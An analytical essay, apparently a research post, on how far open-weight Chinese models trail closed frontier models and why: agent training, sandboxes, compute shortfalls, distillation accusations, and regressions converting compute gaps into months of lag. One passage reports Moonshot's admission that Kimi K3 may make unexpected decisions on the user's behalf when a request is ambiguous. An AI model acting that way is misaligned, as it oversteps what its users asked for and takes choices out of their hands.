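DeepSeek's assessment of its V4-Pro model is more modest. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that the model approached Opus 4.5 in internal tests of agent work and estimates that it trailed the best closed models in reasoning by about three to six months.

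### Did open developers know how to train an agent?

The basic method for training coding agents is the reinforcement learning that DeepSeek used for R1, applied to longer tasks. Moonshot described a version for agents in *Kimi K2* (2025) in July 2025, four months before Opus 4.5. Moonshot generated a large number of examples of agent work to train on, then used reinforcement learning in real and artificial environments.

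Other Chinese developers soon used similar methods. *KAT-Coder-V2 Technical Report* (2026), from the video company Kuaishou, describes training five specialist models in areas such as web programming and terminal commands, then training a single model to imitate all of them. DeepSeek did much the same for V4, with more than ten specialists.

The companies also borrow methods from one another, so one company's discovery can save several others from having to find it themselves. DeepSeek trained V4 with Muon, a method for updating parameters that Moonshot had already adapted for K2. Moonshot used a form of DeepSeek's multi-head latent attention in K3. Lambert (2026), in *Open models in perpetual catch-up*, thinks this open sharing spreads improvements faster than private conversations between Silicon Valley researchers do.

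Open developers may still have lacked Anthropic's exact recipe. They may not have had the best mix of tasks, or may have known less about which kinds of training carry over to new work. Closed developers haven't published enough to compare their methods with open ones.

### Tasks and places to practise

Training a model to program requires tasks that a computer can mark. A developer can take a public software project, undo an old bug fix, ask the model to repair the bug and check the repair with the project's own tests. GitHub has plenty of public code for such tasks, and Lambert expects coding to be the one field where open models stay close behind. A lack of raw material therefore probably explains little of the lag.

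Tests can't measure some things that matter, such as whether a report is clear. For these, DeepSeek writes a list of criteria and has the model itself grade the attempts, while training it to grade better. According to *DeepSeek-V4*, this requires only a small number of human judgements, so it partly replaces the paid annotators a richer company could hire.

Each attempt also needs a sandbox, an isolated computer where the agent can install programs and break things without affecting anything else. DeepSeek can run hundreds of thousands of these at once on a single cluster, and Kuaishou can run tens of thousands. Sandboxes mainly need ordinary processors and memory, so a shortage of AI chips doesn't directly limit them.

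Running so many attempts takes know-how that a new team might lack. For example, attempts are interrupted when chips fail or the cluster's scheduler reassigns them. Restarting those attempts from scratch would fill the training data with too many short ones, which are more likely to finish before an interruption, and the model would learn to write less. DeepSeek avoids this by saving every token as the model writes it and resuming from where the attempt stopped.

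Z.ai had to train its model on agent tasks that vary in length. If training waits for the slowest attempt in each batch, the chips that finish early sit idle. *GLM-5* (2026) presents algorithms that let the model learn continuously from long tasks instead.

Open developers had clearly solved many of these engineering problems by the summer of 2026. It is less clear how many they had solved by November 2025, when Opus 4.5 came out. Moonshot has since released its own sandbox software (codepointer, *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier*), so other followers can skip some of this work.

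### What users teach a developer

Anthropic made its coding product, Claude Code, generally available in May 2025. Users of such a product show the developer which tasks matter and where the agent goes wrong. Cloutier and colleagues found that GPT-5.2 scored higher than Opus 4.5 on their tests but was less pleasant to use, partly because Anthropic had put more work into the software around the model.

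Moonshot and DeepSeek also have users, and Moonshot bases some of its private tests on problems that recur in its users' work. But a developer that releases a model's parameters loses track of much of its use, because customers can run it on their own machines or through another company, where the developer normally doesn't see the traffic. Cloutier and colleagues report that Fireworks, which hosts models for others, processes over 40 trillion tokens a day, twice the volume that OpenAI's API handled at the end of March.

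The faults Moonshot AI admits in K3 are consistent with a shortage of this kind of material. Moonshot warns that K3 may make unexpected decisions on the user's behalf when a request is ambiguous, and attributes this to training that emphasised long, difficult tasks. Users would complain about this behaviour, but a test suite that only checks whether the final program works would not catch it. Moonshot also acknowledges a noticeable gap in user experience between K3 and the best closed models.

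It is hard to say how many months this adds to the lag. Lambert thinks the leading American companies have a better sense of which abilities matter, but he lists user data as one of several advantages that have so far given them only a small lead.

### The cost of long attempts

Training an agent probably takes far more compute than R1's reinforcement learning did. R1-Zero learned from about 5.3 million attempts averaging perhaps 4,000 tokens each. According to codepointer, Moonshot used 51 million sandboxes for K3's reinforcement learning. R1 also uses only 37 billion parameters per token, while K3 uses 104 billion, according to its technical report, *Kimi K3* (2026).

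Suppose each sandbox served one attempt, and each attempt came to 50,000 tokens. That length is invented, but DeepSeek allows contexts ten times as long in its coding tests. With the same formula as for R1-Zero, the total is

51 million attempts × 50,000 tokens × 104 billion parameters × 8 operations ≈ 2.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP,

about 350 times as much as R1-Zero. The 512 chips that trained R1-Zero in eight days would need about eight years. Even if the true figure is ten times smaller, a developer can no longer do this part of the work in a week or two on a small cluster.

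The base models have also grown. DeepSeek trained V4-Pro, which uses 49 billion parameters per token, on 33 trillion tokens. At six operations per parameter per token, that takes about 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, roughly three times as much as V3-Base. The 2,048 chips that trained V3-Base, running at the same speed, would need a little over five months. If DeepSeek had kept its old cluster and waited for Opus 4.5 before starting, pre-training alone would have taken longer than the 4.8 months Moonshot needed to match that model.

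Moonshot's release dates help divide those 4.8 months (147 days). According to *Frontier models need only one text* (2026), Moonshot released K2.5 on 27 January 2026 and K2.6 on 20 April, 83 days later. If it needed all 83 days to develop K2.6, the other 64 days of the delay passed while it was still finishing K2.5. A developer already committed to one model may have to finish it before acting on what it learns from a competitor, so even those 64 days were not necessarily spent finding a method.

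Moonshot could still have lost some of the 83 days to missing knowledge, by trying things that Anthropic already knew would fail. As a rough guess, knowing Anthropic's full recipe would have saved Moonshot up to two months. More compute could also have saved time by letting Moonshot run more attempts at once.

### Can a developer make up for a ten-fold shortage of compute?

In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Z.ai combined, according to Epoch AI's figures. In April 2026 Epoch AI researcher Anson Ho considered whether a developer with a tenth of the leaders' compute might keep up by inventing better methods, copying the leaders' methods, or training on the leaders' outputs. He argued that these close the gap only if they help the developer with less compute more than the one with more. If both become twice as efficient, the larger developer still has the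 equivalent of ten times as much compute.

**Inventing better methods.** A shortage of chips pushes developers to save compute, and DeepSeek has produced several influential methods. But richer companies can test more ideas and check whether they still work in very large models. Ho points out that OpenAI and Google developed most of the major advances, including reasoning models and modern Transformer-based language models. He concedes that those advances might not have needed much compute.

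K3 is a later test of this argument. Moonshot claims that its new architecture, data and training methods made K3 about 2.5 times as efficient as K2, which came out a year earlier. Cunningham and colleagues cite the same yearly improvement for pre-training at the frontier, so by its own figures Moonshot improved as fast as the field but no faster.

**Copying the leaders' methods.** Ho thinks that methods spread between companies, but doubts that this can offset a ten-fold difference. He cites an estimate that a firm's market value rises by 2–3% when other firms working on similar technology raise their research spending by 10%, though he admits that this isn't directly comparable. MiniMax and Z.ai still spend more on experiments than on final training runs, which suggests that copying hasn't much reduced their need to experiment.

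Ho expects distillation, or training on the leaders' outputs, to help most, perhaps cutting the compute a follower needs several-fold. His evidence is mixed. Olmo 3 beat the best open models of its size on several tests with a sixth as many training tokens, but distillation was only part of its training. People preferred GPT-5 to the smaller GPT-5 mini only about 56% of the time, but the smaller model does considerably worse on some other tests. The first example measures savings in data and the second in model size, and neither is easy to convert into savings in compute.

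He concludes that developers with less compute probably can't fully catch up, though he has little data on companies' total compute budgets and notes that the models trained with the most compute aren't always the best. His comparison of spending also leaves out Moonshot and DeepSeek, but Epoch AI's estimates for single models suggest a similar gap. Moonshot used about 4.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP for Kimi K2 Thinking in November 2025, while OpenAI used perhaps 6.6 × 10²⁵ for GPT-5 three months earlier, about sixteen times as much.

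The observed lags are shorter than a tenfold shortage of compute would suggest. Suppose a follower has a tenth of the leader's compute but always knows the best methods available. It can match the leader's model once those methods have become ten times as efficient. At the rates Cunningham and colleagues reviewed, 2.5 to 10 times a year, that takes one to two and a half years. If the follower's compute also triples every year, it takes 8 to 14 months, still longer than the five or six months in the first two matches.

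The difference could come from distillation, or from benchmarks that overstate how good open models are. The shortage for any single model could also be smaller than tenfold, because Anthropic's spending covers serving customers and running experiments as well as training. The calculation therefore doesn't show how much distillation or any other shortcut contributes.

### What developers have reported about chips

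genaiassembling reports in *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report* that Moonshot had to pause new subscriptions in July 2026 because it didn't have enough compute to meet demand for K3. This suggests that Moonshot was short of compute for serving customers, but it doesn't show that the company had been waiting for chips to train K3. However, serving and training can compete for the same compute, and turning customers away also means learning less from them.

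*DeepSeek-V4* contains weaker evidence of the same problem. It leaves some results for Kimi K2.6 and GLM-5.1 blank because their services were too busy to respond. But GPT-5.4 also failed to answer many questions on another test, so an overloaded service doesn't by itself distinguish poor companies from rich ones.

Z.ai has tried to rely less on Nvidia. *GLM-5* reports that the company adapted the model to seven Chinese chip platforms, including Huawei's. That gives Z.ai and its customers more hardware to choose from, but it requires engineering work that a company with enough Nvidia chips could avoid.

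According to genaiassembling's summary, the K3 report argues that open developers spent the previous two years improving post-training and hardly increased the size of their models. Most stayed at around a trillion parameters. A shortage of chips would produce this pattern, because large pre-training runs need the most compute at once, but a belief that post-training was the better investment would produce it too.

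According to Epoch AI, Tang Jie, one of Z.ai's leaders, said in early 2026 that the gap between American and Chinese AI may be "actually widening". He knows what his company lacks, but he has only an outsider's view of what American companies haven't released. Ho also thinks the gap could grow over the next two or three years. American companies are building data centres that cost tens of billions of dollars each, while export controls and low domestic production limit how many chips Chinese companies can get, though they may rent or smuggle some.

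Later measurements don't settle whether Tang was right. In July, scaling01 estimated that Z.ai's ECI scores were rising by 16.2 points a year, faster than OpenAI's 14.3 but slower than Anthropic's 18.1. Including Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had given only to selected users, raises Anthropic's rate to 25.

### Did distillation shorten the lag?

In early 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of training on Claude's outputs. MiniMax allegedly collected at least 10 million exchanges. If exchanges averaged 10,000 tokens, that would be at least 100 billion tokens, about 25 times as many as DeepSeek used to pass R1's abilities on to smaller models. The accusation against Moonshot matters most here, because its K2.6 is the model that matched Opus 4.5.

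The accusation rests on Anthropic's own account, and Anthropic competes with all three companies. DeepSeek had earlier denied a similar charge about R1. Some analysts look for unusual words and phrases that models share, and their findings suggest that DeepSeek switched at some point from training on OpenAI's outputs to training on Google's. Ho isn't sure how much weight to give this evidence, and mentions suggestions that Anthropic's models may have learned from DeepSeek's.

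Distillation is also a normal step inside a company. To merge its specialists into V4, DeepSeek had the final model write its own attempts and compared its probabilities for every possible next token with a specialist's. Training then reduced

loss = sum over specialists of (weight × difference in probabilities).

DeepSeek could do this because it had the specialists' parameters. It could not have used the same procedure with Claude, which gives customers finished text and not the full probabilities. But a developer can fine-tune its own model on that text before reinforcement learning begins, or use a closed model to judge its model's attempts. *DeepSeek-V4* describes its fine-tuning examples only as high-quality and specific to each field, which leaves open whether any came from a closed model.

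Distillation can shorten a lag without teaching the follower the leader's method. Suppose a closed developer spends ten months finding out how to make an agent notice and correct its own mistakes. A follower collects a million examples of the agent doing so, trains on them and releases a similar model three months after the leader. The measured lag is three months, but the follower still doesn't know which tasks and rewards produced the behaviour. Without those examples, it might have needed most of the ten months, so a short lag can hide a large gap in knowledge.

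Researchers disagree about how much this matters. Lambert suspects it is a large part of how open developers keep up, but expects it to matter less as models learn more from their own attempts. scaling01 is confident only that it helps, and lists other explanations for the rapid progress, including training aimed at well-known tests and followers being able to see which direction to take.

scaling01 also proposes a way to check. Closed models often refuse requests about hacking, so followers can't easily copy their answers. If distillation matters a great deal, open models should be unusually weak in that field. K3's results seem to fit. In a simulated attack, it reached step 17 on average, while the leading American models reached step 28.5, according to *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026). It finished the attack once in ten attempts, against six or seven times for the strongest closed models.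 The testers had switched off the closed models' safeguards, so these figures show abilities that ordinary customers could not have copied.

The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure* (2026) likewise suggests that K3's weakness in hacking and mathematics could be a sign of distillation. But closed models answer mathematical questions freely, so the weakness in mathematics needs another explanation, which might also cover hacking. Moonshot may have concentrated on programming, for example. Z.ai's GLM-5.2 was only about four months behind on AISI's narrower hacking tasks, no further than open models were on average in general ability, and Z.ai was not among the three companies Anthropic accused.

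## Do estimates across many models agree with the case histories?

The estimates agree with the case histories that compute matters a great deal, but we can't work out from them how many months a follower lost for lack of it. The largest statistical study compares models' scores rather than their release dates, and it relies on guesses about the size of closed models. Other estimates express missing knowledge as the extra compute needed to make up for it. Converting that into months requires assuming how fast the follower's compute or methods improve.

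### What a regression on 809 models found

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, asked whether leading developers rely on proprietary techniques or mostly on more compute. They collected 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025, took their scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice test, and fitted

log-odds of the score = constant + β × log₁₀(training compute) + period + developer + remainder.

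The log-odds of a score *y* is ln(*y* / (1 − *y*)), after a correction for lucky guesses. The period term captures improvements that the whole field shares, and the developer term captures a company's lasting advantage, its "secret sauce". The remainder is specific to each model.

β came out at 0.79, so ten times as much compute would take a model from 50% to about 69%. Dividing any other term by β turns it into a compute multiple. The term for the last period, from July 2024 to March 2025, is 0.692, which gives

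10^(0.692 / 0.789) ≈ 7.5.

A developer in the first period, from October 2022 to September 2023, would therefore have needed 7.5 times as much compute to get the same score.

Mertens and colleagues then used Shapley averaging to divide the score differences among these causes. Compute explained 32% of the differences across all 809 models and 45% among ten major developers. Developer effects explained 14–18%. Almost half of the variation in the full sample was specific to individual models. Even within one company, a model at the 90th percentile used its compute 41 times as efficiently as one at the 10th.

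Compute looks far more important at the frontier, where it accounts for roughly 80–90% of the top models' performance. The table below splits two changes in log-odds into their causes: the rise in the best score between the first and last periods, and the drop in size of the smallest model that could score at least 15%.

| Cause | Llama 2 70B (30.2%) to GPT-4.5 (84.6%) | Google's Flan-UL2 (16.6%) to Nvidia's Minitron 4B (18.0%) |
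|---|---|---|
| Compute | +2.9 | −1.4 |
| Shared progress | +0.7 | +0.7 |
| Developer | +0.3 | +0.8 |
| Peculiar to the model | −1.3 | 0.0 |
| Total | +2.5 | +0.1 |

In the left-hand column, compute alone more than accounts for the improvement. In the right-hand column, Nvidia reached about the same score as Google with a fiftieth of the compute. Shared progress and the developers' own techniques contributed about equally there.

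An open developer trying to match GPT-4 is more like the cases in the right-hand column, because its target is fixed while methods improve. The 80–90% figure describes how the leaders reached new levels of capability, so it is little help in estimating what a follower needs to reach an old one. But the right-hand column shows only the smallest model to pass a low threshold, which is a best case. The "secret sauce" also includes data, engineering and the use of stronger models as teachers. A model that learned from a teacher looks efficient here partly because the calculation leaves out the compute used to train the teacher.

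### Why a share of the score is not a share of the months

Suppose, as an invented example, that a follower's model is 2.0 log-odds behind the leader's. A roughly hundredfold difference in compute accounts for 1.6 of that, and a roughly threefold difference in methods accounts for the other 0.4, so compute's share of the gap is 80%. But the follower has already ordered its chips, which will arrive in 3 months, and its researchers need 12 months to work out the better method. If it won't start training without that method, the last 9 months of the wait are due entirely to missing knowledge.

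The regression does not account for when a developer could have obtained either input. If every developer had the same amount of compute, compute would explain none of the differences in score, even if a worldwide chip shortage had delayed them all by a year.

The regression also counts some knowledge as compute. For example, Google learned from GPT-3 that larger models were worth training on hardware it already had, but the regression would attribute the resulting improvement to compute. Conversely, because the calculation includes only the operations used to train the model itself, compute that a developer used for experiments shows up as a better method.

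Mertens and colleagues left out ten reasoning models, including o1, because they had no data on how much compute those models use while answering. Their main results therefore don't cover the kind of discovery that separated DeepSeek from OpenAI in September 2024. When they included the ten models, they found that progress at the frontier depended less on compute, though compute was still the largest factor.

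### How good are the compute figures?

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic rarely publish the size of their models. For 16 models, Mertens and colleagues used estimates from LifeArchitect.ai, which they acknowledge are very uncertain. One of the 16 was GPT-4.5, the endpoint of the frontier comparison, estimated at about 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP.

That figure is probably much too high. If OpenAI used as many chips for as long as Denain and Wu assumed, and the chips ran as fast as Meta's did for Llama 3.1 405B, training GPT-4.5 took 1.2 × 10²⁶ to 5.7 × 10²⁶ FLOP, at most a seventh of the LifeArchitect figure. Using this range with β unchanged would lower compute's contribution from 2.9 to between 1.7 and 2.2. Compute would still explain most of the 2.5-point improvement. The −1.3 in the table would mostly disappear, so GPT-4.5 may not have been as inefficient as it looks.

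As a check, Mertens and colleagues repeated the analysis without the 16 uncertain models and again found that compute was the main driver at the frontier. The best remaining model was DeepSeek-V3, which they entered at about 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Epoch AI's estimate is about 3 × 10²⁴, a twentieth of that. The figure from Mertens and colleagues is higher probably because they counted all of V3's parameters, not just those it uses for each token.

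On Epoch AI's figure, DeepSeek trained V3 with only about four times as much compute as Meta had used for Llama 2 70B, 17 months earlier. At 0.79 log-odds per tenfold increase, that would have raised the score from 30% to about 41%. V3 scored 73%. Most of the improvement must then have come from better methods and data, which is the opposite of what the check was supposed to confirm. (The published breakdown for this check also contains an error, since its parts add up to 1.2 while the two scores differ by 1.8.)

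The same miscount may explain why DeepSeek ranks as the least efficient of the ten major developers, at only 2.3 times the efficiency of small ones. The coefficients imply about 10 times for OpenAI and 5 times for Meta, so Meta would have needed about 2.2 times as much compute as OpenAI for the same score. That is close to the 1.9-fold difference between GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 405B, but probably by luck, because the range within one standard error of OpenAI's figure is 1.4 to 79. OpenAI's advantage over Meta also rises to 31-fold when the sample includes only the larger half of the major developers' models.

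Errors in the compute data can understate the role of compute as well as exaggerate it. Random errors would make β too small, and the regression would attribute some of compute's effect to developers or individual models. The effect of overstating compute for the largest models in particular is harder to predict, since this changes both β and the amount of compute that β multiplies.

### Do open models lag in compute by as much as in capability?

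In November 2024 Epoch AI compared the benchmark scores and training compute of hundreds of notable open and closed models released since 2018. Its lead researcher, Ben Cottier, told TIME that the best open model matched closed ones "with a lag of about one year". The lag ranged from about 5 to 22 months depending on the task, according to *Beyond the Binary* (2026).

If open developers also took about a year to reach the leaders' training compute, they could have been waiting for chips and released a matching model as soon as they had enough. But other causes would produce the same pattern. A company that decides a year late to compete will be a year late in both compute and capability, even if it could have had the chips at any time. Meta's slow commitment to matching GPT-4 had roughly this effect.

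Equal lags would also be evidence of a gap in knowledge. A follower that uses as much training compute as the leader did a year earlier has had an extra year to learn better methods, so its model should beat the leader's year-old one. If the two models are only equally good, the follower's methods are about as efficient as the leader's were a year before.

Llama 3.1 405B, released sixteen months after GPT-4, is an example. At 2.5-fold a year, the slowest of the frontier rates that Cunningham and colleagues reviewed, methods would have become about 3.5 times as efficient in that time. A developer using the best methods could then have matched GPT-4 with less than a third of its compute. Meta used nearly twice GPT-4's estimated compute, although its model scored two or three points higher on the ECI. Meta's recipe was therefore probably well behind the best available, partly because Meta deliberately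 chose simple methods.

Open models lagged behind o1 in capability but, by a rough estimate, not in training compute. Epoch AI guesses that o1 took 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train, assuming that OpenAI built it on GPT-4o and used little compute for post-training. Meta had released Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model trained with about that much compute, seven weeks before o1-preview. Open developers still needed four months after o1-preview's release to match its capability. They did so with R1, which Epoch AI estimates took 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP in total, a tenth of its guess for o1.

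More recent data also suggests that capability doesn't simply follow training compute. In April 2026 Anson Ho of Epoch AI reported that the gap in training compute between open and closed models had grown, while the lag in capability had stayed roughly constant. Epoch AI estimated the average gap on the ECI at about 7 points in October 2025 and 8 in 2026. If training compute alone determined the lag, the lag should have grown too. But Ho thinks developers' total compute budgets may have stayed about as far apart as before.

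### Turning a compute gap into months

Suppose a follower's methods are less efficient, so that it needs *m* times as much compute as the leader for the same result. If its compute grows *g*-fold a year, it will have *m* times as much after *t* years, where *g*^*t* = *m*. Solving for *t* and converting to months gives

months = 12 × ln(*m*) / ln(*g*).

If training compute grows fivefold a year, a lab with a third of the compute is 12 × ln 3 / ln 5 ≈ 8 months behind. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) cites Epoch AI's 2024 estimate that compute for frontier training runs grew by a factor of 4–5 a year. The table gives the delay in months for other growth rates.

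| Yearly growth in the follower's compute | 2-fold disadvantage | 3-fold | 4-fold | 10-fold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 12 | 19 | 24 | 40 |
| 3-fold | 8 | 12 | 15 | 25 |
| 5-fold | 5 | 8 | 10 | 17 |
| 10-fold | 4 | 6 | 7 | 12 |

The same lack of knowledge causes a longer delay when chips are scarce. A developer whose compute doubles each year needs two years to make up for a fourfold disadvantage, while one whose compute grows fivefold each year needs ten months. This is another way export controls and secrecy reinforce each other.

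All these figures assume that the follower closes the gap with compute alone, without improving its methods. That is unrealistic, since even a developer that never raises its spending on training benefits from better hardware and algorithms, as *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) points out. If the follower's compute grows fivefold a year and its methods improve 2.5-fold a year, its effective compute grows 12.5-fold a year. It then makes up a 4-fold disadvantage in under seven months instead of ten.

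The formula also assumes that the follower has no spare chips and can't train for longer. If a run would take two months with the leader's method, a threefold disadvantage adds four months of training, half the delay that the formula gives. R1's training on top of its base model took 12 days, so tripling it would have added 24 days. For Meta's 1.9-fold disadvantage in matching GPT-4, the formula gives a delay of nearly five months at fivefold growth, but the extra compute took about one month on the H100s that Meta used.

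A real developer's compute also grows in jumps, when a new cluster opens. A follower that needs twice as much compute as it has might wait a year for the next cluster, or might get ten times as much as it has the following week.

### Liang Wenfeng's estimate for China

In July 2024, two months before o1-preview, DeepSeek's founder, Liang, estimated how far Chinese methods were behind. In an interview with a 36Kr publication, translated in ChinaTalk's *Deepseek*, he said China's best developers might trail the world's best by a factor of two in model structure and training dynamics, and by another factor of two in data efficiency. Together, these gaps would mean using four times as much computing power for the same result.

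That equals about ten months of progress if compute grows fivefold a year, or fifteen months if it grows threefold. Liang also said in the interview that people often put China one or two years behind the United States, but he thought the more important difference was between originality and imitation.

The estimate is a rough judgement by someone who had no inside knowledge of OpenAI or Google, and he gave no calculation. It also describes China's best developers in general. DeepSeek had been trying to close both gaps, and by December 2024 it had trained V3 with about a seventh of GPT-4's estimated compute and beaten GPT-4 on the ECI. This suggests that DeepSeek's own disadvantage was less than fourfold by the end of that year, though it doesn't show that DeepSeek had caught up with OpenAI's newest methods, because GPT-4 was already 21 months old.

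Liang doubted that secrecy could protect a leader for long, saying, "There are no secrets in technology, but replication requires time and cost." Yicai Global's *DeepSeek Founder Says China’s Biggest AI Gap With US Is Computing Resources* suggests that he still sees chips as the larger obstacle.

### How fast do methods improve?

A compute multiple also implies an age for a developer's methods. If the field's methods become *a* times as efficient each year, a developer that needs four times as much compute is using methods about 12 × ln(4) / ln(*a*) months old. The result depends heavily on *a*, and estimates of *a* differ widely.

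| Estimate of yearly progress | Gain per year | Age of methods at a 4-fold disadvantage |
|---|---|---|
| Mertens and colleagues, major developers only | 1.6-fold | 35 months |
| Cunningham and colleagues, pre-training at the frontier | 2.5-fold | 18 months |
| Mertens and colleagues, all models | 3.5-fold | 13 months |
| Cunningham and colleagues, the whole process of building a model | 10-fold | 7 months |
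| Mertens and colleagues, larger models of major developers | 11-fold | 7 months |

The yearly rates for Mertens and colleagues are calculated from their coefficients and the 19½ months between the midpoints of their first and last periods. A single dataset gives yearly rates from 1.6 to 11, depending on which models it includes. The rate of 1.6 isn't statistically distinguishable from no progress.

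These estimates differ partly because they measure different things. A rate for the whole process includes post-training and better data, which a rate for pre-training leaves out. Estimates also vary by subject. On a set of hard mathematics problems, Mertens and colleagues found an 11-fold gain between the first and last periods instead of 7.5-fold, perhaps because some developers had concentrated on mathematics.

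Progress may not be steady enough for a yearly rate to mean much. In the full sample, the period terms are 0.702 for October 2023 to June 2024 and 0.692 for the next nine months. Taken literally, these terms mean that the field's methods became almost eight times as efficient between the first period and the second, and then stopped improving. That is hard to believe because DeepSeek-V3 appeared in the last period. If progress was that uneven, a follower could have been 7.5-fold behind in methods for most of that time without falling further behind, and no single rate would give its lag correctly.

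A multiple calculated from finished models also leaves out the time a follower spends looking for a method it doesn't have. If the estimates for R1 and o1 are roughly right, DeepSeek needed less compute than OpenAI by January 2025, so its disadvantage was below 1 and the formula gives a negative delay. But four months earlier, DeepSeek may still have been trying tree search and process rewards.
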